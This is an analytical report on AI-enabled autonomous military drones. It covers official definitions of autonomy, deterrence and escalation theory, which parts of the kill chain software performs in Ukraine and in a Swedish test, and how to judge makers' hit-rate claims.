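# AI-enabled autonomous drones: what capability claims mean for deterrence and escalation

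## What an autonomous drone is, and what deterrence and escalation mean

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Most military drones have a pilot who steers by radio from a distance. In an autonomous drone, software does part of the pilot's work, such as holding a course, spotting a vehicle in a camera image, following it as it moves or, in some cases, choosing what to attack. This is useful to armies because jamming (radio interference that cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation) defeats many drones that depend on a radio link, and because skilled pilots take a long time to train.

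Governments, armies and manufacturers regularly announce such drones, and other states have to decide how to interpret the announcements. A government that believes its neighbour's drones would stop an armoured attack may drop the idea of attacking. If it believes the same drones could destroy its air force overnight, it may feel pressure to attack first. In both cases it acts on a belief about what the drones can do, which may be wrong.

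### Kinds of drone and the steps of an attack

Reconnaissance drones carry cameras and look for targets. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is small and cheap, and its pilot steers it using live video from its camera, usually straight into the target. One-way attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, fly much further and explode on arrival. A loitering munition circles over an area until a target appears and then dives on it. Interceptor drones destroy other drones in flight. Large reusable drones, such as the American Reaper, release missiles or bombs and fly home.

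These types overlap in practice. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. CSIS reports that Ukrainian crews turn the same FPV airframe into a bomber, a reconnaissance drone or a radio relay by changing what it carries. Ukrainian firms also sell autonomy as small add-on modules that fit short-range drones, long-range drones and gun turrets on ground vehicles. A drone's type therefore reveals little about what it does by itself.

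An attack with any of them has six steps. A person or a machine must find an object, identify it, choose it over other possible targets, authorise the attack, strike, and assess the damage. Soldiers call this the kill chain. In an ordinary FPV attack, people do nearly all of it. One crew uses a reconnaissance drone to find a vehicle and identifies it on a screen. An officer chooses it as the target and authorises the attack, a pilot flies the FPV drone into it, and the first crew checks the damage.

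A drone can be autonomous at one step and not at the next. Target recognition software can find and label objects in the camera image. Terminal guidance can steer the drone over the last stretch to a target that a human has already chosen. Human authorisation is a person's decision, made before the attack, to attack a particular target, so software cannot take over that step. If the step is omitted, a person has decided to launch the weapon but nobody has decided to attack the thing it hits.

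This division of work is old. In the late 1950s the United States built SAGE, a computer network for continental air defence that largely automated the finding of targets. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), SAGE turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were in range, and the operators then ordered the attack.

Public use of the word "autonomous" is seldom this strict. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. According to CSIS, it was the first fully unmanned operation of the war, but people steered the robots by remote control throughout. CSIS adds that Ukraine has no legal definition of autonomy and that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" for anything unmanned. American usage can be as loose. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous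 Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes its approved mission statement, which is about building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", a description that also fits remotely piloted drones.

### Two official definitions

Most people fear autonomous drones because they could both choose and strike targets on their own, and official definitions concentrate on these two steps. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon kept the 2012 wording almost intact, dropping the word "human" before "operator" but defining an operator as a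 person.

The Pentagon also defines a category of semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Such a weapon can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself to the target, and still count as semi-autonomous, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a whole class of target, such as every tank of a certain model, does not qualify.

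In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, it strikes when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. The weapon need not contain any AI, so a land mine qualifies. Software that only navigates, or that locks on to a target somebody defined in advance, does not make a weapon autonomous.

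The two definitions agree on the central cases and part company at the edges.

| Weapon | U.S. Department of Defense | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with terminal guidance onto a vehicle its pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Drone that attacks any tank of one model within an area | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles by itself while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Autonomous |
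| Several drones sent against one particular tank formation, where software decides which tank each one hits | Semi-autonomous | Arguably autonomous |
| Land mine | Outside the directive | Autonomous |

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by the legal forum Just Security, describes a variant of the tank formation case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's text does not settle whether an operator has selected those targets if the swarm now hunts the tanks one by one.

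Both definitions are also changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Readers weighing an American claim made after early September 2026 should check which text was then in force. A United Nations group of government experts has worked for years on a common description. Its December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted a final version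 by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate complained there of fundamental last-minute changes to the text, so the December wording may not have survived. The conference left open whether future rules will be binding, as CNA reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

In public debate, people often skip these definitions and describe weapons by the human's position relative to a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has authorised the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can step in after launch. Just Security matches "in" roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on" to its operator-supervised one.

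A person can be in the loop without controlling the drone to the end. If the pilot picks a truck and the radio link then fails, terminal guidance may finish the attack, but a human still authorised it beforehand. Being on the loop requires a working link and enough time to react. A supervisor whose radio the enemy has jammed cannot stop the attack and is effectively out of the loop.

A drone's hardware also doesn't determine how much control its operator has. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. The same drone could run either way, and an army could switch modes with an order or a software update. Outside observers can photograph the airframe but cannot see which mode it is in. Israel's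 Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that hunts radar transmitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon long before modern AI.

Whether such weapons are already in use depends partly on the definition and partly on the date of the assessment. CSIS, drawing on interviews and 2024 data, concluded that true autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, but it defined true autonomy as a system's ability to pursue goals by itself in complex and unpredictable surroundings. Ukrainian intelligence has since said that the V2U, a loitering munition Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, select and attack targets without an operator. That capability would meet the Pentagon's definition, but not necessarily CSIS's stricter one.

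### Deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making it look not worthwhile. Deterrence by denial makes the attack look likely to fail. For example, a small country might show that it has enough FPV drones along its border to wreck an invading column. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe retaliation. If the same country could not hold its border, it might warn its neighbour that it would respond to an invasion by burning the neighbour's oil refineries with long-range drones.

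Much of the thinking here goes back to the American economist Thomas Schelling. His *Arms and Influence* (1966) separated the power to take or hold something by force from the power to hurt, and argued that the power to hurt is most useful when held in reserve as a threat. A threat works only if the other side knows about it and believes it, so governments publicise weapons they might otherwise keep secret, and are tempted to exaggerate what those weapons can do. For the same reason, a capability claim, meaning a public statement that a weapon can do something, can have effects before anyone has fired the weapon.

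### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and it often involves crossing a limit that both sides had respected. Schelling observed that enemies often keep a war limited without formal agreement by respecting a line that both can easily see, such as a river or the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. In the Korean War, for example, the United States refrained from bombing bases in China, across the Yalu River.

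Strategists classify escalation by intent. Escalation is deliberate when a government knowingly crosses a line, for instance by sending drones against the enemy's capital after months of striking only near the front. It is inadvertent when a government acts intentionally but does not realise that the act crosses a line. For example, one side might destroy a radar that it takes for ordinary air defence, when the other side was relying on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. Escalation is accidental when it starts from something nobody intended, such as a drone that loses its satellite signal, drifts over a neutral country and explodes there.

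With an autonomous drone, this distinction depends on whether a person or software chose the target. If a person chose the radar, the attacker intended the strike but did not foresee how the other side would interpret it. If software chose it from a target profile, the attacker intended the launch but not the strike on that radar. The government that was attacked has no quick way to tell which happened.

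Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) has the standard example of an unstable crisis. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Two states that keep their drones in a few large depots are in a similar position, since whoever attacks first could destroy the other's fleet on the ground. Scattering and hiding the drones makes waiting safer for both.

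### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to defend. The political scientist Robert Jervis made it central to the study of war in a 1978 article, "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma". The security dilemma is that steps one state takes to feel safer often make its neighbours less safe, who then arm in response. Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

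Jervis suggested two ways to judge whether offence or defence has the advantage. The first is to ask whether the defender must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. An interceptor drone that reliably stops a more expensive attack drone shifts the balance towards defence. The second is to ask whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces both sides already have. This second test links the balance to crisis stability.

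States act on what they believe the balance between offense and defense to be, and those beliefs can be mistaken. Before 1914, European governments widely expected the attacker to win quickly, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, with terrible loss of life. Drones also complicate Jervis's question of whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, because a module that improves aim works equally well for an army defending its own trenches and for one advancing on the enemy's.

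### The four parts of a capability claim

A capability claim differs from a demonstrated capability, which is what a weapon has been shown to do under stated conditions, with evidence that others can examine. To check whether a claimed capability has been demonstrated, it helps to break the claim into four parts: which function the software performs, under what conditions, how often it works, and how many such weapons exist. The next three sections check these parts, and the later ones explain the consequences for the military balance, deterrence and escalation.

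The best-known figures for AI in Ukrainian drones come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. This autonomy covers flying to the target, including the last stretch, but not choosing it, and CSIS found that humans still made the engagement decisions. The figures are therefore not evidence about autonomous weapon systems, although they are often cited in discussions of them.

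Conditions matter just as much. Target recognition on these drones once worked at about 300 metres, and CSIS now gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. A maker could truthfully advertise a range of 2 kilometres, even though a soldier would be wise to plan on 1. The success rate is not broken down by weather, jamming or type of target. It also uses a loose definition of success, since Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

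The frequency is less certain than it looks. CSIS reports a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits a starting success rate of about 20 percent. But it also reports that crews used to need eight or nine drones per target, a success rate of 11 to 13 percent, which would make the improvement about sixfold. These figures come from interviews and show the direction and rough size of the change. They are not a hit rate, which is hits divided by attempts and requires a definition of an attempt.

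The fourth part makes the most difference. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. As a crude estimate, if each of those two million drones made one attack, and the AI-enhanced ones succeeded 75 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent, the AI-enhanced drones would account for about 7,500 of some 306,000 successes, or roughly one in forty.

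## Finding out what the drone does without a human

Judging a capability claim requires first identifying which part of the pilot's work the software has taken over. Announcements seldom make this clear. A maker may call a drone autonomous because it holds its course without satellite signals, or because it picks out a vehicle and bombs it. Some of this vagueness comes from marketing. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that war is also a business, and that an AI system helps a company stand out from its competitors.

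Nearly all the autonomous features on offer perform one of five functions: navigation without satellite signals, target recognition, terminal guidance, target selection within an area, and coordination among drones. Makers can automate these separately, so finding out what a drone does without a human means checking each one.

### Navigation without satellite signals

Most drones find their position using satellite signals such as GPS, which jammers near the front block or imitate. One substitute is inertial navigation, in which sensors measure the drone's turns and accelerations and software adds them up from a known starting point. Small measurement errors also add up, so the estimated position drifts from the true one.

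The other substitute uses a camera, as Ukraine's defence ministry described in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry's "middle strike" drones attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Their cameras scan roads, rivers and terrain, and software compares the view with satellite images stored before launch. A match gives the drone its position without any signal that an enemy could jam.

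People still do much of the work. Planners use software to help pick a route around known air defences and jammers, and an operator flies the drone to a particular grid square. The onboard software takes over only once the drone is there.

Bad weather is the obvious weakness of drones that find targets on their own. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine in which an American V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and sent the pictures to a D4, a cheap attack drone that had to find the car by itself. Light rain blurred the D4's camera, and it strayed off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself. The operators did not intervene, which is reasonable on a training field but would be alarming near a neutral border.

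Steckler (2026), a former Army aviation officer, notes in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that camera-based navigation works best on aircraft that fly high, where satellite pictures offer plenty to compare with the camera's view. An FPV drone flying just above the treetops has no such reference, so on most FPV drones the pilot still navigates by watching the video. The ministry gives no count of the long-range drones that can navigate without a pilot.

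A drone can also resist jamming without any autonomy. Steckler reports that a growing number of Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, who flies them all the way to the target. A drone announced as "jam-proof" may simply be controlled by cable.

### Target recognition

Engineers train recognition software on large numbers of labelled pictures. In flight, the software draws a box around anything in the camera image that resembles one of its categories, and attaches a label and a confidence score. The crew or the maker sets the minimum score that counts as a detection. Lowering this threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false alarms, so a maker who advertises only the share of targets found leaves out the false alarm rate.

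Usually, a person looks at the box the software draws around an object and decides what to do about it. Steckler judges that such software handles predefined categories of military equipment "reasonably well", but finds real limits where context matters, such as telling a working vehicle from a destroyed one.

Enemies also try to fool the recognition software. American marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian troops have painted vehicles with zebra stripes, which experts think is meant to confuse software trained on ordinary vehicles. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, and CSIS also says recognition software can see through decoys that deceive the human eye. Steckler puts more weight on the deception. The two views can be reconciled, because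 a new paint scheme or decoy works until the other side has gathered pictures of it and retrained the software. Even CSIS thinks the models need a constant supply of new battlefield data. In *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account of its own winter trials, the Swedish software company Scaleout reports that heavy fog troubled its recognition models and that camouflage or unfamiliar kinds of target degrade them over time.

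Armies differ in how widely they use recognition software. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that virtually all of Ukraine's technological weapons contained some AI, and warned that it makes mistakes. In the same month, according to the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025), American researchers were still working to bring recognition to small drones, and soldiers were searching the video by eye.

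### Why a soldier is harder to recognise than a tank

Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a human but not much more. She said nobody had solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

Some of the difficulty comes from how little detail a camera captures at a distance. At 100 metres, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide covers a width of about 115 metres, or 18 centimetres per pixel. A 7-metre tank seen from the side is nearly 40 pixels long. A standing person is about 3 pixels wide and 10 tall, and a coloured armband is smaller than one pixel. A better lens or a closer approach adds detail, but good cameras are expensive and a diving drone has only seconds left when it gets close.

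Training data is a further obstacle. Ukraine has collected an enormous amount of footage since 2022, but most of it comes from cheap analogue cameras, according to Bondar. In June 2026, *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train targeting models on 500,000 hours of this footage. That is about as many hours as Steckler gives for the latest dataset of the robotaxi company Waymo. But Waymo recorded its hours on the roads where its cars drive, while footage from eastern Ukraine would be a much weaker guide to fighting on a Pacific island. More hours don't make the labels more accurate either. If a person watching the recording can't tell whether the figure by the barn was a soldier, the software learns from a guess.

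Even with sharper images, the hardest part of identifying targets would remain. A tank is a military object by design, but a person's status under the laws of war depends on facts that may not be visible. A farmer and a soldier may both carry a long object across a field, and a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target. The nationality of people and vehicles is just as hard to determine. Both armies drive Soviet-designed T-72 tanks, so even a tank correctly identified as a T-72 may belong to the drone's own side.

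This problem is worse where civilians outnumber soldiers. If software told soldiers from civilians correctly nine times in ten, then in a village of 95 civilians and 5 soldiers it would label about 14 people as soldiers, and 9 or 10 of them would be civilians. Software that looks for tanks doesn't have this problem, because civilians rarely have tanks.

### Terminal guidance, the common form

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target in the video and marks it on the screen. The software then keeps the drone pointed at the target and steers it in, even if the link to the pilot fails. The Kyiv Independent compares the technology to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera.

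A drone that steers itself to a target the pilot has marked typically fails by losing the target. Simple versions follow a patch of the image, which changes when a vehicle drives into shadow or behind trees. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, trains its software to recognise the vehicle itself so that the drone can keep tracking it. Neither kind corrects the pilot's mistakes, so the drone will hit a plywood decoy if the pilot marked one. Once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

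It is the common form largely because it helps when piloted drones are most likely to fail. Jamming is often heavy around valuable targets, and a drone that dives low may drop out of its pilot's radio line of sight, so links tend to break in the last seconds. Software that steers the drone through those seconds saves much of the mission. Following one object that a person has already marked also takes far less computing than understanding a whole scene. The Fourth Law's module costs about $70 according to the Kyiv Independent and $300 according to Steckler, and even the higher price is affordable on a drone that costs less than $1,000. CSIS found that soldiers learn to operate drones with such features in half an hour to a day.

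Armies also like having a person mark the target because that person remains responsible. The weapon falls outside both official definitions of autonomy, and commanders need no new rules to use it.

The Kyiv Independent calls terminal guidance "fairly standard issue" on Ukrainian FPV drones. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that many FPV drones carry some AI, but that most are only as effective as their pilots. Neither source gives a count. Makers advertise large gains in hit rate from terminal guidance, which the next section examines.

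### Choosing a target within an area

Here the software selects the target, as the pilot did with the mark on the screen. It ranks the objects it has recognised inside a boundary and attacks the highest-ranked one. People still draw the boundary, decide which kinds of object count as targets and how to rank them, and launch the drone, but they do not approve the particular object it hits.

A recognition error can now lead straight to an attack, since nobody checks the label first. The ranking can also go wrong when the labels are right. A rule that puts air defence launchers at the top will send the drone at a launcher parked beside a clinic, unless the rule accounts for clinics. Officers may also have good reason at launch to believe that an area is empty of civilians, but that may no longer be true half an hour later.

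Ukrainian developers are cautious about full autonomy. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent that his firm was not pursuing it, and said that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving without making a product people can be sure of. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, would like full autonomy to multiply Ukraine's FPV forces. He thought it was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but saw no prospect yet of mass deployment. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its longest-range drones choose their own targets, because they spend so much time over Russian cities.

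The middle strike drones described by Ukraine's defence ministry are harder to classify. The operator hands over control at the target grid, and the software then recognises military equipment, puts a tracking marker on a valid target and steers the final dive. The ministry's account includes no step at which a person approves the particular vehicle. If no one does, the drones are autonomous weapon systems by the Pentagon's definition, and Ukraine is already using them. If an operator confirms the marker, they are long-range drones with terminal guidance. Ukrainian intelligence's description of the Russian V2U leaves the same doubt. In 2026, a few weapons probably choose their own targets in combat, but outsiders can't say how often.

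### Coordination among drones

Coordination software lets several drones share what their cameras pick up, avoid each other and divide up tasks. Drones can use it whether a human or a machine picks the targets. The Ukrainian company Swarmer designed its software to manage up to 690 drones and has tested it with 25, but a typical deployment uses one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets the target zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the video and can abort the mission. The drones determine the order in which the bombers strike, based on distance, battery and remaining bombs.

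American tests in 2026 followed a similar pattern on a small scale. The software company Auterion (2026) announced in January that one operator had commanded three strike drones at once and destroyed three separate targets at a range in Florida. Auterion wrote that American service members observed the test, but according to a nearly identical text in Defense and Munitions, they conducted it. That discrepancy needs to be resolved before the test can be taken as evidence that ordinary troops can do this. In May, the U.S. Army had one user carry out simultaneous strikes with two and then three long-range munitions. The Army calls the weapon "semi-autonomous (optionally human-on-the-loop)". The Pentagon treats these as two different categories, and the weapon's setting determines which one applies.

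Descriptions of other systems blur the human role. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes software called Fury that assigns tasks to ground and air vehicles in plain language and changes them as the situation develops, with a human "in the loop for supervision", but a person who only supervises is on the loop. Connecting drones is also a smaller step than coordinating them. *Dutch firm uses AI to help drone systems 'talk' on Ukraine's battlefield* (Deutsch and Biesemans, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam company Intelic uses AI to help different drone systems in Ukraine "talk" to one another. Connected systems can share a picture of the battlefield and still leave every attack to a pilot.

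Drones that work in groups need radio links to each other, and Steckler points out that an enemy can jam these too. Sharing information also spreads mistakes, so if one drone wrongly labels something as a target, the whole group may treat it as one.

Actual use of drone swarms is modest. Steckler calls swarming immature and still under the control of at least one pilot, and quotes The Fourth Law's chief executive, who in January 2026 called the state of swarming "overstated". FPV drones in Ukraine still mostly fly one by one under lone operators, Resilience Media reports. The Norwegian Army has received its first swarm drones, based on a design that FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, first flew in 2020 and military personnel tried out in 2024, according to FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*. The number of drones that could swarm is much larger. Auterion puts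 its total for the year at more than 100,000 systems, Resilience Media reports, and any drone running its software can in principle join a swarm after an upgrade. A count of such drones therefore gives little indication of how many actually coordinate.

### What fits on a drone

All five functions face the same constraint. A more capable AI model is usually larger, so it needs more memory and more calculations for each picture. That requires a heavier, more expensive chip that draws more power, and on a small drone the added weight and power use reduce the range or the explosive load.

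Larger models take longer to run. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 60 centimetres in the three hundredths of a second that a small recognition model takes to process one picture. If a larger model needs five seconds to reason about the scene, the drone flies 100 metres in that time, and the truck may have turned off the road.

Steckler reports that the best recognition models available for onboard chips perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. A laboratory score therefore overstates what the drone will do, even before fog and camouflage reduce performance further. The 30 percent is a gap in test performance and doesn't mean that a drone misses 30 percent more often, because a hit also depends on the pilot, the weather and the enemy.

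One way around the limit is to run the model elsewhere and send its output to the drone by radio, but this restores the link that autonomy was meant to replace. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, published by the research institute GovAI in November 2026, bases its analysis on the choice of where to run the model. Small, narrow models run fast on the drone but can't handle many of the complex decisions of a battlefield. Large general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots, can take context into account, but they have not been shown to perform reliably in changing conditions and are too slow for many drone tasks. GovAI therefore expects the most capable autonomy to appear first on a few large, expensive aircraft and on drones that use computers elsewhere, and later on cheap mass-produced drones.

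GovAI also forecasts that most drones will have to wait at least one to three years for an onboard model as good as today's best, if hardware limits stay the same and models keep becoming more efficient at the present rate. That points to late 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps late 2029 or after. The forecast covers only whether a drone can physically carry such a model, not whether the model can fly and fight well enough or fast enough, and GovAI advises the American military to keep training large numbers of pilots for the foreseeable future. Steckler is a research scholar at GovAI, so the two publications are not fully independent, though Ukrainian developers describe much the same situation.

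Leading American companies also keep the weights of their models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, so weapon makers can't retrain those models on military images. Makers can retrain open-weight models, and GovAI finds that the best of these come from China. The chips are easier to get. Nvidia's Jetson boards, the most widely used for running AI on board, turn up in American, Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese drones. When a maker advertises a small drone with "frontier AI" on board in 2026, the drone more likely runs a smaller model or has a radio link to a larger computer.

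### A worked example: the Swedish test

In January 2026, a small drone over a snow-covered Swedish test range found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. The drone was BAE Systems' ALMA, running Scaleout's software. The wider press covered the test only in September, in Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) and in reports such as InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Amir's article whose title begins "Without human intervention".

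People defined the drone's mission, mapped the area where it could act, set its parameters and pressed the start button. The software then detected, identified, located and ranked the objects, chose one and attacked it. A pilot stood by with the link open throughout but never had to step in.

Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026) describes drones that "require no human input and zero external comms". The claim about human input is true only of the minutes after launch. The software, which ran on a small onboard chip, may not need external comms, but the link was open during the test, so the test can't show how the drone would behave without one.

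Scaleout itself was more careful in February, when it wrote that no operator was in the loop "during target pursuit". It described a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and different targets, so this may have been another flight at the same site, Karlskoga. According to Scaleout, users can set how the software ranks targets and run its functions separately or together, depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. Scaleout also lists GPS drift among the causes of error in its position estimates, which suggests that the drone had satellite signals available.

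The weapon was autonomous during that attack under both official definitions. If the standby pilot could have stopped it, it falls into the Pentagon's narrower category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

This makes the test a real demonstration of the fourth function, choosing a target, but under easy conditions. On a test range the organisers know which objects are present, and there are no civilians. The drone chose between vehicles, so the test doesn't show whether it can tell soldiers from civilians. Published accounts describe one successful attack without giving the number of attempts, and BAE Systems Bofors left the hit out of its own press release about the event. Israel's Harpy was choosing among radars decades earlier, with simpler software, because a radar can be identified by its signal. The Swedish test added a demonstration of the same step with a camera, on a small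 aircraft with a commercial chip.

The table marks who performed each function, in the Swedish test and in ordinary Ukrainian practice.

| Function | Ukraine in 2026 | Swedish test |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Human on most FPV drones, machine on some long-range drones | Machine, inside a map drawn by people; probably with satellite signals |
| Target recognition | Human, often with machine help | Machine |
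| Choosing a target within an area | Human, with a few disputed exceptions | Machine, by priorities that people set |
| Terminal guidance | Machine on many FPV drones, after a human marks the target | Machine |
| Coordination among drones | Human, apart from small groups | None, as there was only one drone |

### Questions that settle what "autonomous" means

A few questions to the maker or army that announced a drone will usually show where it belongs in such a table. An evasive answer to the first question is itself informative.

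1. Who picked the object that the drone hit, and at what moment? If a person marked it on a screen, the drone has terminal guidance. If a person only released the drone into an area, the software chose.
2. If the software chose, what limits had people set? Ask for the boundary, the time limit, the list of target types and the rule for ranking them.
3. What does the drone do when the link fails? It may carry on, circle, fly home or crash. If it carries on, ask whether it can attack only what somebody has already marked, or also something new.
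4. Was the link open during the demonstration, and did a pilot stand by? A drone that could have called for help has not shown that it can do without.
5. Does the model run on the drone? If it runs elsewhere, jamming can take the capability away.
6. Which categories can the software tell apart, and on what pictures did the maker train it? "Personnel" is one category, and it includes civilians.
7. If one person commands several drones, does that person approve each target or give one order for the group?
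8. Which of these functions are switched on in the version that troops receive, and who may change the setting?

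## Checking claims about hits and kills in combat

Once it is clear which function the software performs, the next step is to check whether it works against a real enemy. Some claims give a rate, such as a maker's statement that four in five of its drones hit. A rate is reliable only if the failures were counted accurately. Other claims describe an event, such as a report that a drone chose and killed a person by itself. One well-documented case is enough to support such a claim, but the evidence has to show which decisions the software made.

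### Five kinds of evidence

An announcement is the weakest evidence because it doesn't show that the weapon works, though it commits the speaker to a claim and may contain details that others can check later. In late May 2025 a Ukrainian startup reported that its GOGOL-M, a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres, had flown its first autonomous missions against Russian targets. Three days later Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced a battlefield test of a mothership with the same range and load. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that the effectiveness and autonomy of such motherships were still unclear.

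A staged demonstration shows that a function can work at least once, in conditions the organiser chose. An army's formal trial is a stricter version of this. Some demonstrations come close to combat. CSIS reports that the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone on a Ukrainian range against seven jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then sent a V-BAT 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a Buk air defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. This was a single mission with Shield AI's engineers there to help, so it doesn't show how an ordinary crew would perform in routine use. Ukraine's order for more than 200 of the drones is arguably better evidence, since an army at war has good reason not to waste money.

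A maker's combat figures come from use against a real enemy, which makes them much better evidence than test results. But the maker chooses which unit, weeks and definition of a hit to report, and has no reason to publish results from a bad month.

Interviews with soldiers are usually better evidence than manufacturers' claims, because soldiers see the failures and most of them have nothing to sell. But soldiers also remember round numbers and repeat figures they have heard from each other, so ten who agree may be passing on one original estimate.

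The best evidence is an independent count, in which someone with no stake in the result lists every launch and records each outcome by a rule set in advance. None of the figures below comes from such a count. The data for one probably exist, because Ukrainian operators watch drone video together on a streaming system called Vezha and log events such as destroyed vehicles, but outsiders would need access to the logs.

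This order is only a starting point, because a statement that damages the speaker's own interests can deserve more weight than its place in the order suggests. In May 2025, for example, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on short-range drones at the front, although he had commercial reasons to say the opposite.

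### Hits divided by attempts

Suppose an army launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. On the way, it loses 40 to jamming, gunfire or bad weather. The other 60 attack, and 45 of them hit. The hit rate is 75 percent per attack and 45 percent per launch. Both figures are correct, but a maker trying to impress buyers has a reason to quote the higher one.

Comparing two kinds of drone makes the problem worse. Suppose the same army also launches 100 drones without terminal guidance and again loses 40 on the way. Of the 60 that begin an attack, 30 lose their radio link in the final dive, and 12 of the remaining 30 hit. The unit must then decide whether to record the 30 that lost their link as failed attacks or as drones lost to jamming, along with the 40 that never arrived.

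| Measure | Without terminal guidance | With terminal guidance | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per launch | 12 of 100 (12%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 3.75 times |
| Hits per attack, counting broken links as failures | 12 of 60 (20%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 3.75 times |
| Hits per attack, leaving broken links out | 12 of 30 (40%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 1.9 times |
| Old drones per launch, new drones per attack | 12 of 100 (12%) | 45 of 60 (75%) | 6.25 times |

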